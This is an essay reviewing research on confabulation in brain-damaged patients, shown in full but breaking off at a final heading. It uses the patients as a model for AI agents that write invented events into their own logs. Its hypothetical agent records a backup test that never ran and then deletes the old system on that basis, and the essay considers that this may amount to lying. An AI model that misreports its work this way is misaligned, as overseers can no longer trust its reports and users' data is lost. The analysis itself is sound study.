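# Confabulation after frontal brain damage as a model of invented events in AI agents' logs

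## Confabulation in patients and invented entries in agents' notes

Confabulation is a false memory report made without intent to deceive. Some people with brain damage confabulate about their own lives, and some of them act on what they say. One morning a 58-year-old woman in a rehabilitation unit in Bern packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse. She explained that she had to look after her little boy, who had not been fed yet. All her children were adults. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes her as the first of 16 patients with severe amnesia.

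Her illness began when an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall, burst in her anterior communicating artery (ACoA). Such a rupture often damages the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Surgeons clipped the aneurysm the next day, but she remained confused and never again knew the date or where she was. She believed she had several rooms in the building and explained vividly how she had arranged them. She would walk into another patient's room and call it her living room. Once she left a test session to watch her children, saying they were playing on the terrace. She got upset whenever staff told her that her children had grown up. After four months she had not improved, and the unit moved her to a closed ward.

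AI agents make an error that looks similar to the patients' confabulation. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, sometimes for days or weeks, and keeps notes on what it has done. Those notes sometimes contain plausible events that never occurred. It is not obvious whether the patients' disorder explains anything about the agents' error. That depends on exactly what goes wrong in the patients and in the agents.

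### What separates confabulation from lying, delusion and forgetting

*Confabulations (I)*, a review of the field by Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011), quotes the psychologist Morris Moscovitch's description of confabulation as an "honest lie". Unlike a liar, a patient who confabulates is not knowingly hiding the truth. The philosophical paper *Stranger than Fiction* gives the example of Henry, a man with frontal damage and a poor memory. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. The adoption claim looks like a liar's cover story, but Henry has no reliable memory of his past to answer from, and he offers the claim as sincerely as his first answer.

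Sincerity is hard to observe directly, so the suitcase is useful evidence. Someone who says she must feed her son may be joking or making conversation, but if she also packs and leaves, she presumably means it.

Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. The archived entry on confabulation in StatPearls, an online medical reference, describes confabulations as false memories and delusions as false beliefs, but says that research has not conclusively separated the two. A man who is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him, but doesn't claim to remember them doing it, has a delusion and is not confabulating. The case of the woman in Bern is less clear, because her conviction that she had a small child at home was both a false belief and a false memory.

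Confabulation, which puts something in the place of a lost memory, is a separate problem from ordinary forgetting, which leaves a blank. All 16 of the Bern patients had severe memory loss (after a delay, none could recall more than four words from a list), but only six ever acted on confabulations. In Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that follows vitamin deficiency, confabulation tends to fade while the severe amnesia stays, as Lorente-Rovira and colleagues note.

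*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* disputes the view that confabulations must be false, arguing that some represent events accurately. For example, a patient with no memory of yesterday's lunch may say that he had soup and be right. This is a good point about how memory works, but clinicians can usually identify only the reports that contradict known facts. The patients in the literature are therefore mostly people whose reports were false, and those are the reports that need explaining.

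### Four forms, and a word with several meanings

Schnider later sorted confabulations into four forms. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues looked for all four in 29 patients with amnesia.

The smallest unit of confabulation is the intrusion, a word wrongly recalled in a memory test. One of the Bern patients, a 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car, produced 37 intrusions while recalling a word list, whereas healthy people average about one. Most of her wrong words came from other tests, some taken days earlier. Yet she knew where she was, soon managed her daily life independently, and never confabulated in conversation.

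Momentary confabulation, the form researchers report most often, is a false recollection voiced in response to a question or other prompt. A 53-year-old woman in the Bern group confabulated in this way. She did not know the year, and when staff asked where she was, she made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. She also announced unrealistic plans for the day. She told these stories only when someone questioned her and never tried to carry out the plans, and the examiners could not tell from her behaviour whether she believed them.

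The suitcase is an example of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, in which the patient acts on the confabulation and also has amnesia and disorientation. Under the 1996 study's criterion, a patient who said he was going to address parliament did not qualify until he acted on the belief, for example by packing. Nahum and colleagues counted ten such patients. Five repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, and another believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. These patients also confabulate in conversation, so Nahum and colleagues treat the condition as a special case of momentary confabulation.

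Fantastic confabulation is the form that defies common sense. Nahum and colleagues had only one case, a 34-year-old man whose brain had lacked oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he told staff about his spy missions, although he mostly stayed in his room, often in bed. He said that a helicopter had landed in his garden the day before and that armed soldiers had tried to kill him.

Stories like his are memorable but rare. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) report that bizarre or implausible confabulations made up less than 5% of the total in studies from their group. The rest sound like ordinary life, and a listener who does not know the patient cannot pick them out. One of their patients, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend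 who was being admitted to the neurology department that day. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

Researchers use the word "provoked" in different ways. Schnider and colleagues used "provoked confabulations" in 1996 for intrusions on a word list. In StatPearls it means false answers to direct questions, and Nahum and colleagues list "provoked" among the older names for momentary confabulation. The difference affects how to read the best-known result of the 1996 study. Some patients who acted on their confabulations, including the suitcase woman, made a normal number of intrusions, while several who never acted on any made a great many. Schnider and colleagues concluded that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders, but their result separates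 acting on false memories from getting words wrong in a test. It leaves open whether a story told in answer to a question differs in kind from one that a patient volunteers. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues reviewed the wider dispute in 2011, found the evidence inconclusive and questioned whether all four forms are distinct.

### Causes

Sergei Korsakoff described the syndrome of false memories, amnesia and disorientation in the late nineteenth century, and Korsakoff syndrome is still the textbook cause of such false memories. It results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, defines it by a loss of memory and learning in otherwise alert patients that is far greater than their other mental losses. Most of his patients had drunk heavily for decades, but persistent vomiting in pregnancy, cancers of the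 digestive tract and self-starvation can also deplete thiamine. An acute phase of confusion, unsteady walking and abnormal eye movements often comes first. Scans typically show shrinkage in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and in the mammillary bodies, two small structures on the brain's underside.

Kopelman's main case is a 61-year-old man, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. He admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. It was August in the early 2000s, but C said it was December 1976 and gave his age as 42. After about ten weeks in a central London hospital, he told an interviewer that he had been there two days and that he was near the coast of Essex. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because the brother had emigrated, but the brother visited every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, when he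 had actually done that work 30 years earlier.

C had not lost his general intelligence. His IQ was 90, against an estimated 101 before the illness, though he did badly on two tests of planning and mental flexibility. He answered every question about the facts of his childhood correctly but scored zero on the facts of his recent life. On a standard set of questions designed to bring out confabulation, he scored 11 for events in his own life, 9 for time and place and 7 for personal facts, while healthy people of his age scored zero on all three. On general knowledge he scored 2 and the healthy group averaged 5, so he was, if anything, less prone than they were to invent facts about the world. Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008), in *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, found a similar pattern in 42 patients, who confabulated more than healthy people and did so most about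 their personal past and present.

Korsakoff syndrome damages the thalamus and mammillary bodies, which lie outside the frontal lobes. The lobes themselves often shrink too, though how much varies from patient to patient. C had a good deal of shrinkage, and Kopelman attributes the duration of his confabulation to it, but this is an inference from one man's scan. C was on the ward for about twelve weeks, and Kopelman himself writes that spontaneous confabulation usually takes between nine months and three years to subside, so its duration in C hardly needs a special explanation. A firmer reason to think the frontal lobes are involved is that one part of the thalamus damaged by the disease has two-way connections with the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Damage at either end may disturb the same circuit.

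Clinicians today see confabulation that patients act on mostly after other injuries. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, lists ruptured ACoA aneurysms, head injury and encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) as the most frequent causes. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an ACoA rupture, kept walking out of therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. Another, a young lawyer with encephalitis, searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her. One of the Bern patients, a 45-year-old man with a head injury from a motorcycle crash, went to a physician's office and asked to use the telephone because he believed he had to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt with his friends. Strokes, loss of oxygen and dementia can also cause this kind of confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain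 regions in which researchers have found lesions in confabulating patients.

Frontal damage alone does not produce confabulation either. Nine of the patients whom Nahum and colleagues studied had suffered a ruptured ACoA aneurysm, and only four met the definition of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Some of the other five had clear orbitofrontal damage on their scans. Schnider, drawing on longer experience, reports that only a minority of people with the typical disease and the typical orbitofrontal lesion confuse reality for any length of time. Kopelman describes a patient as non-confabulating despite large areas of dead tissue in the medial frontal cortex on both sides. This case is weaker evidence, however, because his table lists as many false answers about personal facts for this patient as for C.

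Lorente-Rovira and colleagues report a dissenting view, from a review of 79 published cases (47 of them ACoA ruptures), that damage to the lower inner part of the frontal lobes is sufficient to cause confabulation. But the review covered only patients who confabulated, so it could not count people with the same damage who did not. A later study with the same lead author as the review included amnesic patients who did not confabulate. Some of them also had damage in that area, and the study concluded that such damage is necessary but not sufficient.

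### How an agent keeps its history

A language model has no personal past like C's childhood, which C lived through and can still draw on. What the model learned in training stays fixed while it works. At each step, software gives the model text (the instructions, the commands it has issued and their results), and the model produces more text, which may include the next command. The agent's only information about its earlier actions is in the text it is given or in files it can open.

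A model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A job that runs for days produces far more text than fits. Developers commonly handle this with compaction, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary, usually written by the model, and the agent continues from that. Many agents also keep files, such as a progress log or a list of finished tasks, and reread them when a new session starts. Both the summaries and the files are notes, meaning accounts of past events that the agent writes and later rereads. If a detail is missing from the notes, the agent has lost it for most practical purposes.

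The surrounding software writes the execution record, a separate document that lists the commands that ran and what they returned. The model isn't involved in writing it, so the record doesn't depend on the model's estimate of what is plausible. It can be incomplete, though, and an agent may have no access to it or never open it.

Suppose an agent spends a week moving a company's customer data to a new system. On the third day, compaction reduces its history to a summary that lists the transfer as complete. On the fourth day, the agent fills in a checklist and writes, beside "backup tested before transfer", that it restored the backup on Monday and all the files matched. The execution record contains no such test. On the sixth day, the agent rereads its notes, concludes from them that the backup is in order, and deletes the old system.

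A manager who saw only the notes would be in the same position as the radiologist with MG. The entry describes something that does happen in such projects, and its wording doesn't show that it was invented. Hospital charts or relatives, such as a brother who visits every week, provide the correction for patients, and the execution record can provide it for agents.

The invented entry shares several features with confabulation. It is a false account of the agent's own past, it fills a gap in the real history, and the agent bases later actions on it. Intent is harder to judge. A model might write that a test had passed because a checklist with a blank would count as failure, and that would be closer to lying. Packing a suitcase more or less settled the question of intent for the woman in Bern, but acting on the entry doesn't settle it for an agent. An agent that deletes the old system because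 of a false note would probably have done so even if someone else had planted the note.

Writers on AI often use "confabulation" as a substitute for "hallucination", to mean any false output of a language model, such as a made-up court case or a wrong date of birth. The clinical sense is narrower and excludes the made-up court case, because it is not a report of anything the model did. The clinical sense is also closer to C's mistakes, which were far more about himself than about the world.

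When the history is missing, why does an agent write a plausible event in its notes instead of "no record"? The agent could have written "no record" beside the backup test. Patients can also leave a blank, as the woman with the suitcase regularly did in memory tests. She never confabulated in them, and when the examiners asked her to recall the words she had just learned, she was usually astonished to hear that there had been a list.

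## What produces a false memory: gaps, habits and wishes

The traditional explanation of confabulation is that patients invent events to cover gaps in their memory. The German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer proposed it in 1901. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, he distinguished spontaneous confabulations, which accompany dream-like ideas, from confabulations of embarrassment, which make up for a memory the patient cannot find. Van der Horst also wrote of confabulation out of embarrassment in 1932. Schnider and colleagues point out that the name implies the patient senses his memory has failed, although van der Horst left open whether the patient covers up the failure consciously. The American Psychiatric Association included the idea in the 1994 edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, which defines confabulations as "recitations of imaginary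 events to fill gaps in memory".

Arnold Pick suggested in 1921 that patients can confabulate without being embarrassed by a gap in memory. He thought the brain fills the gap automatically, just as it fills the blind spot in each eye's view of the world, and the patient never notices that anything was missing.

The explanation understandably appealed to clinicians, because a patient who cannot say what he did yesterday is in an awkward position, and a story gets him out of it. The philosophical paper *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* counts this as a benefit to the patient, who avoids saying "I don't know" and keeps some sense of competence. It also describes secondary confabulation, in which a patient tells a further story to reconcile an earlier one with facts that contradict it, as Henry did when he claimed that his four children were adopted.

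### Questions about things that do not exist

Mercer and colleagues tried to test the idea in 1977. They asked patients very hard questions and later repeated the ones that patients had answered with "I don't know". Before repeating a question, the examiner falsely told the patient that he had answered it the first time, but that the examiner had forgotten to write the answer down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to supply an answer. But the researchers had only assumed that the patients really did not know, and the false story pressured patients to answer.

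Schnider and colleagues avoided both problems in 1996 by including questions about things that do not exist. Fifteen of their 30 questions concerned real people, places and rare words, such as "What is a gazelle?" The other fifteen concerned items the researchers had made up, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" The examiner told patients only to answer as well as they could. A patient who explained any of the made-up items had certainly filled a gap.

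Twelve healthy people answered an average of 0.8 made-up questions. The ten amnesic patients who had never acted on a confabulation averaged 1.1. Five of the six who had acted on one took the test, and they averaged 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.50).

With only five patients in one group, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and 3.2 is much higher than 1.1. The individual results are more informative. The published figures imply that two of the five patients answered seven and eight of the made-up questions, which accounts for nearly all of the group's average. The man who wanted to telephone about the deer hunt answered none. The woman with the suitcase answered one, which is within the healthy group's range. Some patients who act on confabulations may also have a habit of inventing answers, but these two cases show that a patient can act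 on confabulations without that habit.

Another weakness of the questionnaire is that it asks about general knowledge. Confabulating patients go wrong mostly about their own lives, so they might invent personal events but not answers to these questions. Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, a set of 165 questions, addresses this by including questions about the patient's own past among 30 that a healthy person would answer with "I don't know". Half of the 30 are personal, such as "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016) gave the battery to 13 confabulating patients. The patients did best on personal facts such as their age and address, and their scores on the "I don't know" questions were not significantly lower. Nahum and colleagues used a version of the same battery and found invented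 answers to the "I don't know" questions so rare that they did not analyse them separately. Dalla Barba and La Corte believe that results like these refute the gap-filling account.

These findings refute the idea that patients fill every gap they meet, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that patients confabulate out of embarrassment. Nobody is ashamed of not knowing what he did on a particular day decades ago, or of never having heard of Princess Lolita, and the researchers chose these questions because "I don't know" is the normal answer. Embarrassment should arise when a patient cannot answer a question that anybody should be able to answer, such as what he did yesterday or how long he has been married, and those are the questions on which patients confabulate.

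Patients' behaviour on the ward is better evidence against embarrassment as the cause. The woman in Bern packed her suitcase before anyone had asked her a question. She was unaware that her memory was failing, so she had nothing to cover up, and she was astonished when a memory test exposed a gap. The case of the 53-year-old woman in the same study, who told false stories only in answer to questions, is harder to interpret. Schnider and colleagues describe her as unconcerned about her memory, but they also report that she played down any suggestion that it was bad, as someone hiding embarrassment might.

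### Whether there is a gap at all

The gap-filling account also assumes that the patient has failed to store the memory. Schnider and colleagues tested storage separately, with three recognition tests that used drawings of objects, nonsense shapes and made-up words. In each test, patients saw 120 items one after another and said whether each had already appeared in that run. About 20 other items separated the appearances of a repeated item, too many to hold in short-term memory. Patients who acted on confabulations did about as well as the other amnesic patients on all three tests, and some scored in the normal range.

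Schnider and colleagues concluded that confabulating patients need not have a gap in memory. This goes somewhat further than the tests allow. Twenty items took less than a minute to present, and recognising a picture after a minute is much easier than recalling yesterday's lunch. A repeat of the drawings test an hour later is more persuasive. The patients who acted on confabulations mistook pictures from the first run for pictures in the second, so they must have kept some record of what they had seen and misjudged when they had seen it.

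This may also explain why such patients act with so little hesitation. A patient who recalls a real memory from the wrong time finds no gap that might alert him to the error, and Schnider and colleagues suggest that he acts on the memory just as a healthy person acts on a correct one.

Intrusions seem to arise differently from the confabulations that patients act on. Some patients in the 1996 study acted on confabulations without making an unusual number of intrusions, and others made unusually many intrusions without acting on confabulations, a pattern called a double dissociation. Across the whole group, the number of intrusions did not predict who would act on their confabulations (P = 0.9), although the patient with the most intrusions, 65, did act on hers.

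Patients who produced more intrusions also tended to recall more of the correct words. The correlation with correct recall after a delay was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. They also did better at verbal fluency, a test of how many words a person can produce under a simple rule. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search their damaged memory more widely and so find more wrong words along with more right ones. The woman hit by a car, who made 37 intrusions, fits this explanation well, because she also recalled 11 words on her fifth attempt at the list, more than anyone else in the study. The explanation remains a guess, because when Nahum and colleagues looked for the link again in 2012, intrusions in their patients were unrelated to any other test result.

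### Gap-filling in answers to questions

Nahum and colleagues gave the made-up questions to most of their 29 patients and, unlike the 1996 study, also counted momentary confabulations. Patients who answered more of the made-up questions also confabulated more on Dalla Barba's questionnaire (a correlation of 0.69). Nahum and colleagues took this as some support for Bonhoeffer's idea, at least for momentary confabulations.

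The support depends heavily on one man. Only 15 patients completed both questionnaires, and 11 of them answered none of the made-up questions, although all 11 confabulated at least once on the other questionnaire. The 34-year-old who talked of spy missions had the highest score on both. Without him, the correlation recalculated from the individual scores that Nahum and colleagues published falls to about 0.30, which could easily be chance in 14 patients.

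Reduced mental flexibility had a stronger association with momentary confabulation. The trail making test measures how easily a person switches between tasks by how much longer he takes to alternate between numbers and letters than to join numbers in order. This extra time alone accounted for 70% of the variation in momentary confabulations. Patients also confabulated more when answering questions if they did badly on one of two measures of reality filtering, Schnider's name for the early process that signals when an activated memory does not concern the present. That association held only for questions about the patient's own life, and it depended on including questions about the date and place. Nahum and colleagues concluded that momentary confabulation has several causes, including gap-filling.

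Again, the patients who acted on their confabulations showed no particular tendency to fill gaps. They answered an average of one made-up question, compared with 0.4 for the others (P = 0.28). Patients with many intrusions did not answer more made-up questions either.

The gap-filling account fits some of the false answers that patients give to questions, though even there the evidence is thin. It does not explain intrusions, or why patients pack suitcases or look for court files. Whether it explains fantastic confabulation remains open, because the only patient tested filled gaps readily but also failed most of the other tests he took.

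### Habits, displaced events and scripts

Even when a patient fills a gap, the gap does not determine what he fills it with. Dalla Barba and colleagues tested their 13 patients twice, about a year apart on average, and sorted the confabulations by content. The patients produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second.

The largest group, 37% at the first test and 36% at the second, consisted mainly of habits that the patient took for single events. For example, a patient in hospital might say he went to work yesterday and had dinner at home as usual, describing his life before the illness. Another 19% were real events that the patient had moved to the wrong time or place, like C's job as an aircraft technician. In 18% to 20%, the patient confused one event with a related one, or one family member with another. A similar share were plausible inventions with no recognisable source.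 Bizarre content was very rare.

Patients were also fairly consistent. They confabulated again on 45% of the questions that had drawn a confabulation the first time, and in 73% of those cases the new answer had the same type of content. If the types had come up at random, only about a quarter would have matched. Some of the consistency must come from the questions themselves, since a question about yesterday evening tends to draw an answer about habits. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that patients say whatever comes into their heads.

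Dalla Barba explains the preference for habits with a theory of temporal consciousness, the capacity to experience something as part of one's own past, present or future. He distinguishes it from knowing consciousness, the awareness of impersonal facts such as who is president. As Dalla Barba and La Corte describe the theory, an event changes the brain, but the change doesn't mark the event as past or as earlier than another event. Temporal consciousness places it in the person's own past, present or future. A single event usually leaves a fragile trace, and a repeated event leaves a stable one. A healthy person remembers last night's dinner from the fragile trace of that evening. A confabulating patient has lost such traces or can't reach them, but his temporal consciousness still operates, using only the stable ones. He therefore experiences a dinner he has often eaten at home as last night's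 dinner.

The theory covers the present and the future as well as the past. A patient called MB told his examiners that he was looking forward to the end of the session because he had to buy new clothes. He also tried to leave his hospital room, saying that a taxi was waiting downstairs. Another patient, CA, a 67-year-old with Korsakoff syndrome, was asked how her illness had begun. She said that a sore throat had kept her home from school and that her mother had called the doctor.

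Dalla Barba's group tested the central claim in an experiment (Serra et al., 2014). Participants studied items that appeared either once or four times, and later had to recognise them and tell the two sorts apart. Confabulating patients tended to say they had seen the repeated items only once. Amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this mistake, and the patients who made it more often also produced more habit confabulations. This is fairly direct evidence that confabulators mistake repeated things for single ones. It doesn't show that the mistake causes the confabulations, since the same damage might produce both.

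The theory also offers a reason why some amnesic patients do not confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte locate temporal consciousness in the hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe that the brain needs to form new memories of events. Patients who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides are profoundly amnesic, but when someone asks them about yesterday, they say they don't know instead of confabulating. None of the patients in the review of 79 published cases had damage to the hippocampus. The review included only patients who confabulate, but that does not matter here because the claim is only that every confabulator has at least part of a working hippocampus. Some patients with partial damage do confabulate, which is consistent with the claim.

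Dalla Barba's theory could also fit the case of the woman with the suitcase, who confabulated about her children but left blanks in word tests. She had spent years looking after small children, but she had no routine of learning word lists that could replace the list she had forgotten.

The theory has more trouble explaining the story MG told the radiologist about a friend in the neurology department. Nothing suggests that he had ever taken a friend there, so no habit of his own could have produced it. Dalla Barba and La Corte respond that when no habit fits, a partly damaged hippocampus may produce the best available explanation of the patient's situation. MG was in a hospital waiting for a scan and needed a reason to be there. People know roughly how a hospital visit goes, who accompanies whom and how one doctor refers a patient to another. Psychologists call this general knowledge a script,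 and MG's story follows one closely.

This is a sensible description of MG's story, but it weakens the theory. If the hippocampus can supply habits when they are available and inferences when they are not, almost any plausible confabulation will fit. Dalla Barba and La Corte also accuse their rivals of putting a little man in the frontal lobes to sort true memories from false ones, but a hippocampus that infers explanations is open to the same complaint. Burgess and McNeil, who in 1999 described a patient who replaced specific events with routines, explained the habits differently. They blamed a failure of executive function, the brain's planning and control of behaviour.

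Confabulations can also draw on things that never happened to anyone. Fotopoulou (2005), in *Confabulation*, describes a woman, Dora, who dreamt that rats had come into her house. A week later she insisted that rats had really been in her room the day before, because she remembered her fear so clearly. Patrick's ward had a rare woman's name. He could not remember what the ward was called, but one afternoon he said that a woman of that name had spoken to him from the television and told him to look after his head. He had evidently retained the name but forgotten where it came from.

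### Wishes

Fotopoulou mainly wanted to know whether patients confabulate what they would like to be true. Some of her patients' stories suggest that they do. Harry, a former businessman, described a glorious day when the president of the United States visited his office and they talked about golf as equals. Anna said that her sister had recently taken her back to their childhood home in Scotland. The sister had died more than 20 years earlier, and Anna had not seen the house for more than 40.

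Anecdotes of this kind prove little, because a researcher who looks for wishes will remember the wishful stories. Fotopoulou therefore compared 13 patients with severe confabulation to three groups: non-confabulating patients with frontal damage, non-confabulating amnesic patients, and healthy people. In her first experiment, the spontaneous confabulations of patients with damage on both sides of the brain were biased towards pleasant content. A recognition experiment found a similar bias, and the patients' difficulties with time and with telling real events from imagined ones did not fully explain it. In the third experiment, participants recalled emotional stories, some of which put them in the central role. The confabulating patients distorted the stories in ways that improved their own image, and neither amnesia nor poor executive function accounted for this.

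The first of these results may have a simpler explanation. Before their illness, patients usually had a home, a job and people who depended on them, and almost any habit from that time will be more pleasant than life on a ward. If patients merely mistake old habits for recent events, their confabulations will look like wishes. The story experiment is harder to explain by habit, because the patients first heard the material during the experiment and had no old habits to confuse it with. It is therefore the best evidence that motives affect what patients remember.

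Many confabulations are unpleasant. Dora's rats frightened her. Another of Fotopoulou's patients, Tony, remembered that during his stroke his brain had exploded and parts of it had fallen to the ground, where his daughter picked them up with tweezers. The man in Nahum's study who believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter can hardly have wished for their deaths. Korsakoff reported a similar case in 1891. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, add that patients who act on their confabulations mostly pursue ordinary obligations, such as business meetings and family duties, and show no obvious preference for happy confabulations.

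Fotopoulou has a partial answer. She claims that confabulations support the patient's view of himself, which a story can do without being pleasant. For example, a man who believes he has enemies may feel important. She studied one patient whose confabulations were wishful and another whose confabulations were paranoid, and argues that both built their false memories around values and goals they had held before the illness. But if flattering and threatening stories both count as self-serving, it is hard to say what kind of story would count against the theory. The prediction that confabulations are mostly pleasant was easier to test, and the unpleasant cases limit how far it applies.

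Liverani and colleagues asked whether pleasant material interferes with reality filtering, the process whose failure makes patients confuse past and present. They recorded the brain activity of 19 healthy people who looked at pleasant and neutral photographs in two runs and had to pick out repeats within the current run only. The group had earlier found an electrical signal of reality filtering over the front of the head, 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. In the new study, this signal was equally strong for pleasant and neutral photographs.

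The experiment is a limited test of Fotopoulou's theory. The participants were healthy and made few mistakes, correctly rejecting 96.2% of the pleasant pictures and 96.7% of the neutral ones in the second run. Fotopoulou also found the effect in how people see themselves, which a photograph of a pretty landscape doesn't involve. Liverani and colleagues accept that motives may still influence what patients confabulate about, and perhaps how eager they are to talk about it.

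### Why a false memory occurs and what it contains

Much of the disagreement about wishes disappears if we separate why a patient accepts a false memory at all from why the memory has the content it does. Schnider makes this distinction when he says that gap-filling may explain what patients' false ideas are about, but not why patients act on them. Fotopoulou's theory also allows for this distinction. She thinks emotion affects confabulations because damage to the orbital and medial frontal cortex releases emotional associations that a healthy brain keeps in check. On this view, a wish gives a confabulation its subject, but the patient would not have believed it without the damage.

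In the case of the suitcase, the woman's years as a mother explain why she thought of a hungry little boy, but not why she believed that he was waiting for her that morning. Most mothers of grown children have the same memories without believing that a small child is waiting for them.

The false entry about the backup can be divided in the same way. Its content most resembles MG's story, because it follows a script. People who move data to a new system commonly restore a backup and compare the files, and a language model has learned from many texts about such work. Habit in Dalla Barba's sense is a less convincing source, because the model has not spent years restoring backups. Even a complete account of where the wording came from would not explain why the agent recorded a test that had not taken place. The entry's plausibility also does not show that the agent tends to fill gaps. Testing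 for that would require asking it about something that certainly never happened, as Schnider and colleagues did with Princess Lolita.

We still need to explain why the patients accept what comes to mind. A lawyer in hospital with only a broken leg would probably think of her files on Monday morning, just as the young lawyer with encephalitis did. She might worry about them briefly, but she would not get out of bed to look for them.

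## How a retrieved memory is checked, and how the check fails

Psychologists use the term monitoring for checking a retrieved memory before accepting it as true. A healthy lawyer in hospital dismisses the thought of her files so fast that she barely notices. In Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa's influential account, confabulation is above all a failure of monitoring.

The account began by distinguishing two ways of remembering. In associative retrieval, a cue brings a memory back without effort, as a song may bring back a holiday. In strategic retrieval, the person has to set up cues, look for a memory and evaluate what comes back. Moscovitch (1989) traced confabulation to faults in strategic retrieval, which depends on the frontal lobes. He also cited the psychologist George Talland, who concluded in 1965 that confabulation modifies and recombines pieces of the patient's real experience,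 "employing the mechanisms of normal remembering". If Talland was right, confabulating patients and healthy people draw on much the same material, but healthy people are better at finding the right pieces or rejecting the wrong ones.

Moscovitch's patient Henry, who said that his four children were adopted, was 61. Surgeons had clipped an artery near the ACoA after a bleed, and large parts of both frontal lobes then lost their blood supply. Scans showed no damage to the temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, so he probably still had plenty of memories to retrieve.

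### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a healthy woman where she spent New Year's Eve two years ago. Nothing comes to mind, so she plans to work out where she was living at the time and who her friends were. A person who can't form such a plan has to rely on whatever the question brings to mind. He may say he doesn't know, although he would recognise the evening at once if a friend described it.

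Patients with frontal damage do seem to have this kind of trouble. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews early studies of patients whose damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. These patients recalled fewer events from their lives than healthy people did. Their recall correlated much more strongly with their scores on tests of planning and carrying out plans than with their scores on standard memory tests. In another of the reviewed studies, researchers sampled sixteen events from participants' lives over an extended period and later interviewed them about the events. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and used no strategy of their own to order them, but they described the events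 they did recall in as much detail as the healthy participants.

The plan has to yield cues. "New Year's Eve" is a poor cue because it fits dozens of evenings, whereas "the winter the boiler broke" may fit only one. If the cue stays vague, the woman may retrieve an evening from another year, a blend of several, or what she usually does on New Year's Eve. Vague cues are a second possible explanation for why Dalla Barba's patients reported habits as single events. The trace of last night's dinner may still exist, but the patient's cue may have been too general to retrieve it.

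A good enough cue activates the memory. Moscovitch treats this step as automatic, with the hippocampus and the regions around it returning whatever matches the cue, whether or not it answers the question. If damage has destroyed the memory or the hippocampus itself, the person retrieves nothing and says so. That would be amnesia without confabulation, as in patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain.

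When a memory does come back, the woman senses, before she has had time to think, whether it is the one she was looking for. Gilboa and Moscovitch call this the feeling of rightness and attribute it to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. When we search for a forgotten name, for example, "Martin" may feel wrong and "Marvin" right, though we couldn't say why. If this process breaks down, a false memory can feel as right as a true one, so the patient has no reason to check it further and may well act on it.

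Deliberate evaluation is slower and relies on reasoning. The woman may remember fireworks over a harbour and feel fairly sure of them, then realise that she had a broken ankle that December and could not have travelled. A patient who cannot evaluate memories this way may accept ones that contradict what he knows. Moscovitch writes that patients sometimes notice the contradiction but explain it away with a secondary confabulation. When Henry's interviewer asked whether it all sounded a little strange, Henry laughed and agreed, but still maintained that he had been married for four months.

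Henry's answer also shows why the model needs a last step, the response. A healthy person who doubts a memory holds it back and searches again with a better cue. A patient may doubt the memory but give it as the answer anyway, or may stop at the first memory that comes to mind. In a word-list test, a fault at this step could produce intrusions that the patient would reject if the examiner read them back.

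Healthy people need the later steps surprisingly often. Burgess and Shallice (1996), in *Confabulation and the control of recollection*, asked healthy volunteers to think aloud while they recalled everyday events from their recent past. The volunteers also recalled wrong events and details, some of which resembled confabulations, but unlike confabulating patients, they tended to notice and correct their mistakes as they went along.

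In this model, then, a patient confabulates only if he retrieves a wrong memory and accepts it. This would help explain why so many people with frontal damage do not confabulate. Fotopoulou describes a similar proposal about the brain, the "dual-lesion" hypothesis, which attributes confabulation to frontal damage combined with amnesia. The hypothesis fits the Bern patients' amnesia, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because several of them had both amnesia and frontal damage and never acted on a confabulation.

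### Retelling stories and judging sentences

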